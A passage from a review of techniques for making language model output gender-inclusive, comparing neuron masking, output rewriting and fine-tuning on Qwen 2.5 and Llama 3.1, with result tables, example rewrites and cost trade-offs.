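| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | 7.98 → 8.15 | 5.91 → 5.93 | 14.19 → 14.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | 4.06 → 4.12 | 2.51 → 2.69 | 6.43 → 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 7.55 → 8.44 | 13.22 → 13.55 | 22.44 → 22.13 |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 6.91 → 7.01 | 5.86 → 6.62 | 10.12 → 10.13 |

Masking raised the share of feminine and masculine words whenever the researchers requested them, though often only slightly. It clearly raised the share of neutral words in one of four cases. The instruction alone had already reduced masculine and feminine words to about 1% or less of the neutral English rewrites, which left little to improve.

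According to the paper's summary, feminine words became rarer in all the masculine rewrites, but its detailed results show increases in two of the four cases, from 0.89% to 1.54% for Llama and from 0.60% to 0.72% for Qwen. The effects are also sensitive to the minimum values. For Qwen's feminine rewrites on GCGender, the chosen values gave an increase of 0.07 percentage points, while changing one value at a time gave results between −0.22 and +0.08.

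Two graduate students judged 200 rewrites with masking and 200 without. In their judgment, 99.0% and 94.4% of the masked rewrites expressed the requested gender, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% of the others. These results are better evidence for the method than the word counts, but they combine all three categories. One student also thought masking changed the meaning more often.

Masking had mixed effects on individual neutral rewrites. "The chairwoman announced her decision" became "The chair announced the decision" without masking and "The chairperson announced their decision" with masking, both of which are neutral. For a sentence about a fireman who carries a child to safety, the rewrite without masking was correct, but the one with masking contained the ungrammatical phrase "rescued the child escape".

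The three categories are fixed and describe words rather than people. The neutral list includes "they", "manager" and "student" but no neopronouns, so a model could score well without ever writing "xe". Masking also affects the whole sentence. In one feminine rewrite, both the fireman and the child he had rescued became female. You and colleagues tested only English, where neutral words are common, so the results don't show whether a model has separate neurons for the Italian schwa or *xier*.

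### Cost, languages and evidence of benefit

| Method | What developers need | Languages in these studies | Evidence from non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting finished text | rules or sentence pairs, from about 2,000 to several million | English, German, Portuguese, Italian | 82 non-binary people among the 294 German raters |
| Training on altered text | labelled text, replacement rules and access to the model's parameters | Dutch, Swedish, English | none, only test scores |
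| Switching off neurons | sentences in each category and access to the model's activations | English | none, only word counts and two student judges |

A company that uses another firm's chatbot usually can't change its parameters or switch off its neurons, but it can run a rewriter on the chatbot's output. Rewriting is therefore easier to adopt than further training or switching off neurons, and it has the most evidence for languages with gendered endings. However, the rewriter can introduce errors of its own. Further training costs little for a small system like the Dutch one and much more for a large chatbot. Switching off neurons requires no training, but developers have to find the neurons again for each model.

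Even the German ratings measure approval of sample paragraphs. To find out whether a method reduces misgendering, researchers could ask non-binary people which forms they use, produce texts about them with and without the method, and have them mark every word that misgenders them.
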